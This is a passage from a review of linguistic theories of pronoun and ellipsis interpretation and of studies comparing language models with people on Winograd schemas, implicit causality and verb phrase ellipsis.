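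The study's main limit is that it measured surprisal only in small or older models. GPT-4o's answers to direct questions were closer to people's choices than the six models' average on five of the eleven comparisons, further away on five and equally close on one. "In fact" did not disturb GPT-4o's answers, which is evidence against treating the smaller models' reversal as typical of language models. Its 23% on "whenever" is hard to interpret, because it could reflect how well GPT-4o understood the sentences or how it understood "more acceptable".

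A later study, *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026), adapts classic experiments from cognitive science to test how a referent's prominence, its distance from the pronoun and interference from competing referents affect models' interpretation of the pronoun. These factors affect how easily a reader finds an antecedent, but the study does not test whether "every", "not" or "if" has made an antecedent unavailable. The three studies of those operators tested no model released after 2024, so their results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

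## How readers choose between possible antecedents

In Winograd's sentence about the city councilmen who refused the demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", "they" could refer to either group. Readers choose the councilmen, but switch to the demonstrators when "feared" becomes "advocated", because with each verb only one antecedent makes the second clause a sensible explanation of the first. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) spell out the knowledge behind this switch in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A council that fears violence from demonstrators has a reason to refuse them a permit, while the demonstrators' own fear of violence would rarely be a reason to refuse. The council also has a reason to refuse if the demonstrators advocate violence, but advocating violence itself would not explain why it refused.

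This knowledge is not always enough to identify the antecedent. Kocijan and colleagues repeat an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler, "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers now generally take "they" to be the demonstrators, although what councils and demonstrators want has not changed. Another example begins "Barbara has two sons, Carl and David, but Ann has no children" and continues "Her children are in elementary school". Only Barbara has children, yet readers naturally take "her" to mean "Ann's" and are then puzzled by the contradiction. Readers therefore use wording as well as facts, and theories of pronouns differ mainly in how they combine the two.

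### Prominence and centering theory

The simplest theory is that a pronoun refers to whoever is most prominent, usually the subject of the previous clause. Barbara Grosz, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein developed this idea into centering theory, which describes how attention moves from one sentence to the next. Each sentence ranks the people and things it mentions, in English with the subject first, then the object, then the rest. The "centre" of a sentence is its link to the previous one: of everything the previous sentence mentioned, it is the highest-ranked item that comes up again. The theory has two main rules:

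- If a sentence uses any pronoun for something in the previous sentence, it uses one for the centre.
- Speakers prefer to keep the same centre and to make it the subject. If they change the centre, they prefer the new one to be the subject.

The story about Sue, who drives too fast, is an example. In "Mary races her on weekends", Mary ranks above Sue, but the centre is Sue because only Sue appeared in the previous sentence. "She often beats her" mentions both women again, so its centre is Mary, who ranked higher in the sentence before. The centre therefore changes from Sue to Mary on either reading, but Mary is the subject if "she" is Mary and the object if "she" is Sue. Under the rules, the first reading is preferred, and it is also the one that Webber and colleagues mark.

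The theory gets this result without any knowledge of racing, but it can't explain the council sentence, because a ranking by grammatical role gives the same answer for "feared" and "advocated". *Indefeasible Semantics and Defeasible Pragmatics* compares several such preferences with the readings that people chose. In one example, the preference for subjects, the preference for parallel positions and the previous chain of pronouns all favoured Tommy, but people chose Billy, the more plausible reading given common sense. In another, common sense favoured a boy over Tommy, and people were divided. Prominence therefore looks like a default that plausibility often, but not always, overrides.

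### Coherence relations

In 1979 the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs proposed that readers need no separate procedure for pronouns. Readers look for a coherence relation, which is the link they infer between two clauses, such as cause, result or parallel. In finding it they also settle what the pronouns refer to. For the council sentence, the reasoning would go roughly as follows:

1. "Because" signals that the second clause explains the first.
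2. The reader looks for a general fact that would make fear of violence a reason for a refusal, such as "authorities refuse to permit what they fear will do harm".
3. In that fact, the party that fears is also the party that refuses.
4. The councilmen refused, so "they" are the councilmen.

When the verb is "advocated", readers can use the fact that authorities refuse people who seem likely to do harm. The party that advocates violence is therefore the one refused, so "they" refers to the demonstrators.

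If Hobbs is right, changing the relation between two clauses should change who the pronoun refers to. Most people would indeed continue "Sally frightened Mary because she …" with something about Sally, and "Sally frightened Mary, so she …" with Mary's reaction. When two clauses make parallel statements, readers match object with object. In Kehler's example, "Margaret Thatcher admires Hillary Clinton, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", they take "her" to be Clinton, even though Thatcher was the more plausible object of Bush's worship when Kehler devised the sentence. A general preference for subjects would also have favoured Thatcher.

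The passive version of the council sentence is harder for Hobbs's theory to explain. It has the same "because", and readers interpret it using the same facts, so the steps above should again lead to the council. Grammatical form needs some role of its own in the theory.

### Implicit causality

Verbs also influence whom a reader expects to be the cause. "She" refers to Sally in "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying", but to Mary in "Sally feared Mary because she was so terrifying". The verb suggests that the cause lies with its subject ("frightened") or its object ("feared"), an effect linguists call implicit causality.

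The words "so terrifying" also help the reader, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the verb's effect alone. Evelyn Ferstl and colleagues (2011) asked people to complete fragments such as "Kate accused Bill because …" for 305 verbs. They scored each verb from −100 (all relevant completions were about the object) to 100 (all were about the subject). "Amused" scored 67, meaning that about 84% of the relevant completions were about the subject, and "applauded" scored −84, meaning that about 8% were. *John praised Mary because he?* (2021) describes another method, which uses a meaningless word so that the ending gives no hint. People read "John praised Tim because he was a dax" and say who they think is a dax.

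### Kehler and Rohde's probabilistic account

Kehler and Hannah Rohde combine prominence and coherence in one formula, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(referent | pronoun) ∝ P(pronoun | referent) × P(referent)

The left side is the probability that each person is the one meant, given that the speaker used a pronoun. P(referent) is the probability that the speaker would mention that person next, before the reader sees whether the speaker uses a pronoun or a name. It depends largely on the verb and the expected coherence relation. P(pronoun | referent) is the probability that a speaker who mentions that person would use a pronoun instead of a name. Prominence affects this term, because speakers use pronouns more readily for the previous subject. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each product by the total for all candidates gives the probabilities.

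Suppose a story begins "John infuriated Bill" or "John praised Bill", and the next sentence starts with "He". The percentages below are invented:

| | "Infuriated" | "Praised" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker mentions John next | 75% | 30% |
| Speaker uses "he" for the subject | 80% | 80% |
| Product for John | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Speaker mentions Bill next | 25% | 70% |
| Speaker uses "he" for the object | 20% | 20% |
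| Product for Bill | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Chance that "he" is John | 0.60 / 0.65 = 92% | 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% |

Seeing "he" raises the chance that John is meant from 75% to 92% in the first story and from 30% to 63% in the second. After "praised", Bill was more likely to be mentioned next, but a speaker who meant Bill would probably have used his name. If the rates of pronoun use for John (80%) and Bill (20%) were close enough, Bill would still be the more likely referent, as he was in some experiments.

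Researchers can test this by giving people the same story openings with and without the pronoun and asking them to continue the story. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from an experiment that Rohde and Kehler published in 2014. Adding the pronoun raised the share of continuations about the subject by 16.8 percentage points after verbs like "infuriate" and by 35.2 points after verbs like "praise". In the invented example, the increases are 17 and 33 points. Other researchers have found the same extra preference for subjects in Mandarin, German and Catalan.

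The formula can also account for the passive council sentence if the reader takes the rest of the clause into account. Suppose "feared violence" fits the council four times as well as the demonstrators, and speakers use a pronoun for 80% of subjects but only 10% of nouns in a "by" phrase. The council then scores 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the demonstrators score 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so readers should favour the demonstrators by two to one. In the active sentence the council is the subject, so readers should strongly favour it.

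The account is probably too simple in its strong form, where a referent's predictability affects P(referent) but not the speaker's choice between a pronoun and a name. *Does referent predictability affect the choice of referential form?* (2021) used a computer model to estimate how predictable each of 9,758 references was in a collection of English texts. As the account requires, writers used pronouns more often when the previous mention was a subject. But predictability also affected the form they chose, even when the analysis controlled for grammatical role, distance and other features. The formula still holds, since it is a theorem of probability, but its two parts are harder to separate.

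### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using sentences like the one about the council to test machines for common sense. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words. Each sentence contains two noun phrases and a pronoun, and the change in wording changes which noun phrase the pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

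Levesque added conditions to exclude shortcuts. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" does not qualify, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast does not qualify either, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together in text. People also had to find both sentences in a pair natural and easy. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. The correct answer depends on the word that differs between the two sentences, so a program that always picked the nearer noun would get about half of them right.

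Such pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection contains 273 sentences. The only competition, in 2016, began with 60 pronouns from books and other published texts. The best of six programs scored 58%, not much better than guessing. In May 2019 a language model with extra training on similar problems reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

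Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, concluded that beating it did not demonstrate common-sense reasoning. Some sentences could be solved by word association after all. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Roofs and repairs are often mentioned together in text, so a program can choose the roof without understanding the accident. Other researchers found associations of this kind in 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. When they corrected for shortcuts, generous scoring and overlap with training material, existing models' scores fell considerably.

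The test's designers also mistakenly assumed that a machine would have to use common sense to interpret these pronouns, as people do. The collection covered a narrow range of knowledge, with only one schema about what people believe about each other's beliefs. These are good reasons not to infer common sense from a score of 90%, but they don't show that a model with that score lacks it.

Other researchers built WinoGrande to make shortcuts harder. They collected about 44,000 items from paid contributors and used a program to remove those with obvious statistical clues. People often describe WinoGrande as a test of pronouns, but *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that it replaces the pronoun with a blank. Its creators reported 94% accuracy for people and 79.1% for the best model they tested, and OpenAI later reported 87.5% for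 GPT-4.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, reworded WinoGrande items so that the blank came at the end. They tested several sizes of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT, all from 2024 or earlier. Every model did worse on the new wording, and the largest Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%.

Memorising the original items could explain the drop in scores, so Gevers and colleagues searched the training texts of two older model families. They found none of the WinoGrande items in Pythia's training text and 22 (1.7%) in a collection like the one used for the first Llama. Pythia's scores also fell, and the Llama models were not significantly better on the 22 items than on the rest, although a comparison with so few items could easily miss a modest difference.

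The scoring also changed with the wording. For an original sentence, the researchers inserted each candidate and measured the probability of the words after it, such as "is too large" after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase". For a reworded sentence, they measured the probability of the candidate itself, which gives a common word an advantage over a rare one even if the model has interpreted the sentence correctly. Gevers and colleagues consider their new scoring the better measure, but the drop from 78% to 70% followed changes in both wording and scoring.

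Comparing two sets of items removes part of this problem, because the scoring changed in the same way for both. On 100 sentences from the original Winograd collection, many of which are on the web, the largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 88% to 66%. On 100 WinoGrande items whose answers had never been published, its score fell from 79% to 70%. The larger drop on the original sentences suggests that the model had memorised some of them, although they may also have been harder to reword. High scores on the original collection therefore overstate what these models could do with new examples.

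### Implicit causality in language models

Implicit causality is narrower than Winograd schemas, which mix many kinds of knowledge, and researchers have detailed human results for hundreds of verbs. Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, tested 25 LSTMs, an older type of network, and two early transformers, GPT-2 XL and TransformerXL. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers used 246 of Ferstl's verbs in sentences about two people of different genders, such as "Sally feared Bob because …", so that the pronoun a model predicted next would identify one of them.

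GPT-2 XL followed the human pattern. Verbs like "frightened" lowered the surprisal of a pronoun referring to the subject, and verbs like "feared" lowered it for one referring to the object. TransformerXL showed the effect only for subjects, and the LSTMs showed almost none. A study of other early models, *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021), found the effect in English and Chinese but little or none in Spanish and Italian, which usually omit subject pronouns.

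The verb's bias also affects how people parse sentences. In "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who was routinely letting food go to waste", the clause beginning with "who" describes the chef. Readers usually expect such a clause to describe the nearer noun, the aristocrats. But "scolded" makes them expect a reason, and a description of the chef could supply one, so they read "was" faster after "scolded" than after "studied with". None of the models' predictions showed a reliable effect like this, and they strongly favoured the nearer noun after either verb.

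Davis and van Schijndel then compared the networks' internal representations of different words. Each layer represents every word as a list of numbers, and in both transformers the list for "who" was more similar to the list for "chef" after verbs like "scolded". The networks had apparently encoded the relevant information without using it to predict the next word. This evidence is indirect, though, and the test sentences came from a small set of originals.

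In "Fred thought Amy hated him", grammar prevents "him" from referring to the person who hates, so that person's gender has no immediate effect on how people read the pronoun. *Incremental Processing of Principle B* (Davis, 2022) found that the person's gender did affect four models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-3. They gave "him" a lower surprisal after "Amy hated" than when a man's name replaced "Amy". The models had learned something about the rule, since they expected "him" not to match the excluded person's gender, but they did not use it to filter antecedents as people do.

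Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, ran psychological experiments on ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, presenting each item 1,000 times. When completing fragments like "Gary feared Anna because …", ChatGPT used a pronoun referring to the object 95% of the time after verbs like "fear" and 0% after verbs like "scare". Vicuna's figures were 89% and 1%. Both models had the right bias, but they were close to all-or-nothing. Ferstl's participants were less uniform, at least for verbs like "amused".

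Cai and colleagues also tested whether the previous discourse affects parsing. In "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with the rifle", the rifle may be the hunter's weapon or belong to the poacher. People more often take the rifle to be the poacher's if the story has mentioned two poachers, because "with the rifle" then identifies which one is meant. Neither model showed this effect. ChatGPT assigned the rifle to the poacher 6% of the time whether there was one poacher or two, and Vicuna did so 36% and 37% of the time. As in the 2020 study, the discourse affected how the models handled pronouns but not how they parsed sentences.

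A third experiment tested inferences that connect sentences. In one story, Sharon steps on a piece of glass and calls desperately for help, and the question is whether she cut her foot. People often say yes, because a cut would explain the call. ChatGPT said yes to such questions 51% of the time, compared with 95% when the story mentioned the injury and 26% when nothing in the story called for the inference. Vicuna said yes about as often when the story called for the inference (25%) as when it didn't (20%).

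Sagi (2024), in *Large Language Models and Human Discourse Processing*, compared language models with people on two pronoun tasks from earlier experiments. The models did reasonably well, but they were influenced more than people were by biases in the language and less by world knowledge, such as knowledge of causes. In Kehler and Rohde's terms, this would be like giving too much weight to the speaker's habits with pronouns and too little to who is likely to be mentioned next.

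Lam and colleagues tested those two parts directly, with two sizes of Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. They used 271 verbs and gave both people the same gender. Surprisal can't distinguish the readings in that case, because "he" has the same probability whether it means John or Bill, so the researchers asked the models questions in four different ways. Only some combinations of model and question produced the human pattern. The closest match came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 when it answered yes or no to whether the next sentence, or the pronoun, would refer to the subject:

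| Difference in choices of the subject | People | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Between verb types, no pronoun given | 47.2 points | 19.4 points |
| Between verb types, pronoun given | 28.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Effect of the pronoun, "infuriate" verbs | 16.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Effect of the pronoun, "praise" verbs | 35.2 points | 31.0 points |

The pronoun affected the model nearly as much as it affected people, but the verb affected it less than half as much. This agrees with Sagi's result. It looks very different from ChatGPT's 95% and 0%, but Cai's fragments ended in "because", so the model had to give a cause. Lam's ended in a full stop, so the model also had to predict that an explanation would come next, as people often do after "John infuriated Bill". The models may have learned the verbs' biases but been less likely to predict an explanation.

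The match with the human figures for the pronoun is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the people wrote continuations while the model answered yes or no. When the models were given the same task as the people, their results were generally the least human-like.

*HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 models with 1,905 people on ten tasks, including implicit causality. Models were scored on how closely the distribution of their answers matched that of people's answers, so a model that always gave the most popular answer lost points. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-4o was no more human-like overall than GPT-3.5, and a later version of Mistral was less human-like than an earlier one.

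### Noticing that a pronoun is ambiguous

Sometimes the right response is not to choose. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used 1,930 sentences, some with one reading much more likely than the other and some without. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is probably Matthew, while in "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", "him" could be either man. People and models could answer that the pronoun definitely or probably referred to one of the candidates, or that it was mostly ambiguous.

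On the clear sentences, GPT-4o chose the expected person 79.5% of the time, about as often as people (76.8%) and much more often than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (43.1%). These figures count "definitely" and "probably" answers together. People chose "mostly ambiguous" much more often on the ambiguous sentences than on the clear ones, while GPT-4o's answers changed only slightly and Llama's hardly at all. Other instructions could make the models accurate on clear sentences or good at detecting ambiguity, but not both.

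Both models also did much worse with women's names and pronouns than with men's. On a stricter measure that required the answer "definitely", GPT-4o scored 34.9% on sentences about women and 52.3% on sentences about men. People scored 49.1% and 52.9%. Both sets of sentences required the same knowledge, so part of the models' error did not come from reasoning about the discourse.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), the newest comparison with people, tests a related skill. It used 174 Reddit comments containing a form of "they" and asked whether the pronoun referred to a group, to one specific person or to no one in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt"). Readers have to work out who "they" are, sometimes from earlier comments, but do not have to choose between two named candidates. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, got 94.5% right, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet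 5.5 all scored above 91%. The majority answer of 48 people with some background in language study was right 86.2% of the time. Only one of the 73 participants beat Kimi K3, scoring 95.7% on a smaller set of comments.

These scores measure agreement with Hartmann's own classification, which treats "everyone" and "no one" as plural. Many participants called them generic instead, but accepting that answer would have raised the better participants' average only from 78.5% to 79.7%. Hartmann also left out comments that remained ambiguous in context, so the models never had to recognise that a comment was ambiguous.

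They did have to recognise when a comment was not clear on its own, and GPT-5 was poor at this. When told to look up the surrounding discussion only if necessary, it did so for 14 of the 34 comments that required it. With looser instructions, it did so for 28 of the 34, but also for 78 comments that were clear without it. It was 84% accurate on the comments for which it looked up the discussion and 94% accurate on the others. Hartmann suggests that the extra text confused the model, though the model may also have looked up the discussion for harder comments.

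## How omitted words are recovered

A pronoun such as "they" at least tells the reader that it stands for several people or things. An ellipsis may leave only "did" or "too" behind, and sometimes it leaves nothing at all. Three kinds appear in the studies below:

- Verb phrase ellipsis omits a verb and the words that go with it but keeps an auxiliary such as "did" or "will". "Susan read *War and Peace* but Mary did not" means that Mary did not read *War and Peace*.
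- Sluicing omits everything in a question except the question phrase, as in "John talked to Mary about a new book, but I don't know which book".
- Gapping omits a verb and keeps the words on either side of it, as in "Paul and John were watching the news, and Mary a movie".

*Ellipsis-Dependent Reasoning* (Hardt, 2023) describes three steps in recovering an ellipsis: noticing that something is missing, finding the antecedent and rebuilding its meaning where the words were omitted.

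Gaps are hard to detect because "did" marks one in "John did too" but is an ordinary verb in "John did his homework", and gapping leaves no auxiliary to mark the gap. *Computing Ellipsis Constructions* (Cavar, Tiganj and colleagues, 2024) reports that spaCy 3.7, a widely used program for analysing sentence structure, treated "Mary" in the gapping example as the subject of "movie". The program analysed the sentence correctly when the researchers put "was watching" back in.

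The next step is to find the antecedent, and there may be more than one candidate. In "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't", the omitted words could be "hope to succeed" or "succeed", and readers choose "succeed". The antecedent may also come after the gap, as in "I don't know which book, but John talked to Mary about a new book".

Recovering omitted words can take more than repeating the earlier ones. In "John reads a book, but Paul and Mary a newspaper", the missing verb is "read", although the first clause has "reads". The second clause of "Will Jimmy greet Jill first, or Jill Jimmy?" omits "will", "greet" and "first" from three different places. If the antecedent contains a pronoun, the reader also has to decide whether the pronoun keeps its referent (the strict reading) or takes a new one (the sloppy reading).

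### Deriving the strict and sloppy readings

In "Bill likes his boss, and John does too", John may like Bill's boss (strict) or his own (sloppy). Dalrymple, Shieber and Pereira, in *Ellipsis and Higher-Order Unification*, derive both readings of such sentences from one equation. If "his" means Bill's, the first clause has this meaning:

likes(bill, boss-of(bill))

"Does too" attributes some property to John. Call it P. The first clause attributes the same property to Bill, so applying P to Bill must give the meaning of the first clause:

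P(bill) = likes(bill, boss-of(bill))

To find P, one replaces "bill" on the right-hand side with a variable, x. The symbol λ (lambda) marks the result as a property, so λx. likes(x, boss-of(bill)) is the property of being someone who likes Bill's boss. As "bill" occurs twice on the right, there are four possible solutions:

| Solution for P | Meaning when applied to John | Status |
|---|---|---|
| λx. likes(bill, boss-of(bill)) | Bill likes Bill's boss | Excluded |
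| λx. likes(bill, boss-of(x)) | Bill likes John's boss | Excluded |
| λx. likes(x, boss-of(bill)) | John likes Bill's boss | Strict reading |
| λx. likes(x, boss-of(x)) | John likes John's boss | Sloppy reading |

Dalrymple and colleagues exclude two of the solutions by requiring that the "bill" from the subject become x, because John replaces Bill as the subject of the second clause. The "bill" from the pronoun may become x or stay as it is.

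The equation also explains why people reject the reading in which Bill likes Bill's boss and John likes Ed's boss. If "his" means Bill's, Ed does not appear in the equation, so no solution can include him. If "his" means Ed's, the right-hand side is likes(bill, boss-of(ed)) and the only acceptable solution is λx. likes(x, boss-of(ed)), so both men like Ed's boss.

The method also works for gapping, but the unknown is a relation between two things instead of a property of one. For "Paul watched the news, and Mary a movie", the equation is P(paul, news) = watched(paul, news). Solving for P gives the relation of watching, and applying it to Mary and a movie gives the meaning of the second clause.

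None of this determines which reading people choose when both are available. *Real-time resolution of VP ellipsis ambiguity and processing depth* reports three experiments on how people read sentences such as "Bill liked himself, and John did too", where the strict reading is that John liked Bill and the sloppy reading is that John liked himself. The first experiment, with 360 participants, found no clear preference. The second, with revised sentences, found a preference for the strict reading. In the third, participants also answered questions about what the omitted phrase meant. Those who answered correctly preferred the strict reading, and those who answered incorrectly preferred the sloppy one. So a language model that favours either reading without further context is not obviously making a mistake.

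### Identity of form or identity of meaning

Linguists disagree about what the omitted phrase has to share with its antecedent. Supporters of syntactic identity think the two must have the same words in the same structure. On this view, "John does too" is "John likes his boss too" with some words left unspoken.

In an example from Poppels and Kehler (2017), someone says of an exam, "I wasn't sure if I had passed it," and adds, "As it turns out, I did." Here "I did" means that the speaker passed, but it would mean that the speaker failed if the first sentence had "failed" instead of "passed". Both versions raise the same question of whether the speaker passed or failed, yet the listener can recover only the verb that the speaker used. The example doesn't show whether the listener relies on the verb's form or its meaning, because "pass" and "fail" differ in both.

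Jorge Hankamer and Ivan Sag drew a broader distinction, based on the idea that omitted words are present in the underlying sentence. As Miller, Hemforth and colleagues describe it, "She really did" after "Mary wrote a letter" contains an unspoken "write a letter". In "She did it in just a few minutes", "do it" is complete as it stands, and the listener interprets it much as they would a pronoun.

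Strict readings are a problem for the simplest version of syntactic identity. Copying "liked himself" into the second clause of "Bill liked himself, and John did too" gives "John liked himself", where binding theory requires "himself" to refer to John. Only the sloppy reading should then be available, but readers in the second experiment preferred the strict one. Using "him" in the copy would allow the strict reading, but the two phrases would no longer be identical. Copying "likes his boss" allows too many readings, because the new "his" could refer to Ed. A theory based on copying words therefore also needs a condition on their meaning. People also accept some ellipses in which the omitted words would differ in form from the antecedent. In "The letter needed to be answered, but nobody did", for example, the antecedent is passive and the missing phrase is active.

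Identity of meaning avoids these problems, but it comes in two versions. In the older version, the first clause is ambiguous. "Bill likes his boss" attributes to Bill either the property of liking Bill's boss or that of liking one's own boss, and the second clause repeats whichever property the speaker meant. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the first clause as unambiguous and find the alternatives when they solve the equation.

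An example from Östen Dahl, slightly simplified, separates the two versions: "John knows he is a fool, but Bill doesn't, even though his wife does." This can mean that Bill doesn't know that he himself is a fool, but his wife knows that Bill is. If the second clause takes its property from the first, that property must be knowing that one is a fool oneself. The third clause should then take the same property, and the wife would know that she herself is a fool. The equation gives the right result because the reader solves it again for the third clause. Without its negation, the second clause means knows(bill, fool(bill)). One solution is λx. knows(x, fool(bill)), and applying it to the wife gives the intended meaning.

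The equation depends on knowing which parts of the two clauses correspond. In the example about the boss, Bill corresponds to John because both are subjects, but grammatical position is not always a reliable guide. Dalrymple and colleagues leave finding the corresponding parts as a separate problem and suspect that its solution is not purely linguistic.

### Parallelism in discourse

In *A Theory of Parallelism and the Case of VP Ellipsis*, Jerry Hobbs and Andrew Kehler propose that the reader looks for a way to make the two clauses parallel, and in doing so arrives at an interpretation of the ellipsis. Two clauses are parallel if they describe similar properties. Properties are similar if they have the same predicate, or imply properties that do, and if the people or things they apply to are identical or similar. People and things are similar if they have similar properties.

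For the sentence about Bill and John, the search goes as follows:

1. "Does too" leaves the second property open, so the reader takes it to be liking, as in the first clause.
2. Bill and John are similar because both are people.
3. What John likes has to be similar to what Bill likes, so it is also someone's boss.
4. The person whose boss it is must correspond to "his" in the first clause. The reader can treat the two as the same person, Bill, which gives the strict reading. Or the reader can make them similar by giving them similar links. As "his" refers back to Bill, its counterpart refers back to John, which gives the sloppy reading.

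Readers look for parallels even where a sentence has no ellipsis. Hobbs and Kehler take an example from a physics textbook, in which a ladder's centre of gravity is 10 feet from "the foot" and a man is "10 ft from the top". The sentence doesn't state that the man is on the ladder or that "the top" is the top of the ladder. Readers infer both facts by treating each half of the sentence as a description of a weight acting at some point on an object.

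Strict and sloppy readings also occur outside verb phrase ellipsis. "John revised his paper, and Bill did the same" has both, and so does "Only John revised his paper", which can mean that nobody else revised John's paper or that nobody else revised their own. If one person says "I revised my paper" and another replies "Me too", the reply is naturally given the sloppy reading, that the second person revised their own paper. A rule for deleting verb phrases would not cover these cases, which is a good reason to look for a more general explanation.

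Hobbs and Kehler also test their theory on a more complicated sentence: "John revised his paper before the teacher did, and Bill did too." It describes four acts of revision, and the question is whose paper was involved in each. If "his" means John's, one might expect six readings:

| John revised | The teacher then revised | Bill revised | The teacher then revised | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
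| John's | John's | John's | John's | Yes |
| John's | John's | Bill's | Bill's | Yes |
| John's | John's | Bill's | John's | Yes |
| John's | John's | John's | Bill's | No |
| John's | the teacher's | John's | the teacher's | Yes |
| John's | the teacher's | Bill's | the teacher's | Yes |

The equations of Dalrymple and colleagues generate all six readings, so they need an additional rule to exclude the unavailable one. Several earlier theories allowed only two or three. Hobbs and Kehler get the five available readings without an extra rule. Suppose that in the first half of the sentence the teacher revised John's paper. In the second half, the paper the teacher revised can again be John's, or it can have the same owner as the paper Bill revised, just as the two papers in the first half have the same owner. It can therefore be Bill's only if Bill revised his own paper.

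The evidence for the missing reading comes from linguists' own judgements, which most people would have to write out to check. The examples without ellipsis are more persuasive because anyone can hear both readings of "Only John revised his paper". The theory's drawback is that it depends on everything the reader knows. Similarity is a matter of degree, and Hobbs and Kehler accept that people with different beliefs may find different parallels or none. The theory also doesn't predict which of the available readings a listener will choose, so listeners still have to use the purpose of the conversation to work out whose boss John likes.

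### How far context decides

A listener can sometimes recover omitted words from context, without an antecedent. When a friend reaches for a pan that has just come out of the oven, "I wouldn't if I were you" makes sense even if nobody has spoken yet.

In *A probabilistic account of VPE interpretation in context*, Geiger and Xiang distinguish two strategies listeners might use. In the identity strategy, the listener matches the ellipsis with a phrase someone has said. In the discourse strategy, the listener looks for the most prominent idea that fits, whether or not anyone has put it into words. The hot pan example doesn't rule out the identity strategy, because a listener who finds no spoken antecedent may make one up as a last resort.

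The situation can affect how people interpret omitted words even when the text contains an antecedent. Geiger and Xiang, in *Ellipsis in context*, found that people could still use prominent information from outside the text to construct an antecedent.

In a later study, *At the Syntax-Discourse Interface*, Geiger and Xiang (2021) wrote discourses in which the antecedent and the wider context supplied different information. In an invented example, Ann and Beth are in a café where the only cake is lemon cake. Ann says "I'd like some cake", and Beth replies "I would too." The antecedent mentions only cake, but the context specifies lemon cake, so listeners could take Beth to have asked for either. Geiger and Xiang found that the antecedent and the context interacted in a complex way, which rules out many simple models of how people interpret ellipsis.

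This only partly supports an explanation based on discourse. If listeners relied only on the most prominent idea, they should have been able to take "I did" to mean "I failed" after a remark about passing, since both outcomes were equally at issue. According to Geiger (2020), two kinds of explanation remain possible. Either the grammar of ellipsis itself depends on the whole discourse, or it requires an identical antecedent and listeners use the discourse to add to what the grammar provides. Poppels and Kehler favour a model closer to the first kind, in which an ellipsis refers to something in the discourse much as a pronoun does.

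### GPT-3 on paired sentences, 2023

Hardt designed a test to measure how much difficulty an ellipsis adds. Each sentence with an ellipsis was paired with a version that restored the omitted words. For example, "William went running. Harold did too" was paired with "William went running. Harold went running too", and the question for both was "Did Harold go running?" If a model answers correctly only when the words are present, the ellipsis probably caused the errors. Hardt generated the items from lists of 12 subjects and seven activities, and used 500 elliptical and 500 full examples for each of six structures. Every structure had one version with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No".

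The test covered five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: davinci-003, davinci-002, curie-001, babbage-001 and ada-001. The table shows how the two davinci models, the strongest of the five, did on the elliptical sentences. In each example, the answer to "Did John go running?" is "Yes".

| Structure | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences | "William went running. John did too." | Nearly perfect |
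| Two main clauses | "William went running, and John did too." | Nearly perfect |
| Antecedent in a subordinate clause | "Because William went running, John did." | 48.8% to 85.8% for the two subordinate structures |
| Ellipsis in a subordinate clause | "William went running after John did." | As above |
| Ellipsis before its antecedent | "Because John did, William went running." | Lower still |
| Two actions | "William didn't go running but John did", followed by the reverse for shopping | Lower still |

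On all four of the harder structures, both models did much better when the omitted words were written out. Curie and babbage often failed on the full sentences too, so their scores are weaker evidence about ellipsis. Ada scored close to chance throughout.

Nearly all the errors of the two davinci models were wrong "No" answers. If the models had linked "did" to the wrong verb phrase, they would probably have given wrong "Yes" answers too. They seem instead to have recovered nothing, which would leave no reason in the text to answer "Yes". Hardt asked for "Yes" or "No" and did not offer "the text doesn't say" as an answer. If about half the items required "No", a model that always answered "No" would score about 50%, which puts the lowest score in perspective.

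Hardt concluded that GPT-3 did not understand text in anything like the way people do. The pairs are good evidence that ellipsis caused the models trouble, but a comparison with people also needs results from people, which the study did not include. Some of its sentences are awkward, and a person might well hesitate over "William went running after John didn't", which belongs to the "No" version of one of the subordinate structures. The full sentences also make the question unusually easy, because they put "John" right next to the words about running, so a model could answer by matching words without interpreting the sentence. This may explain part of the gap in scores.

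Davinci-002 had a higher overall score than davinci-003, although davinci-003 was officially the more powerful model. Davinci-002's entire advantage on ellipsis came from sentences with the antecedent in a subordinate clause.

OpenAI has long since replaced all five models. Later studies changed the sentences and the task as well as the models, so they do not show whether newer models would still do poorly on Hardt's sentences.

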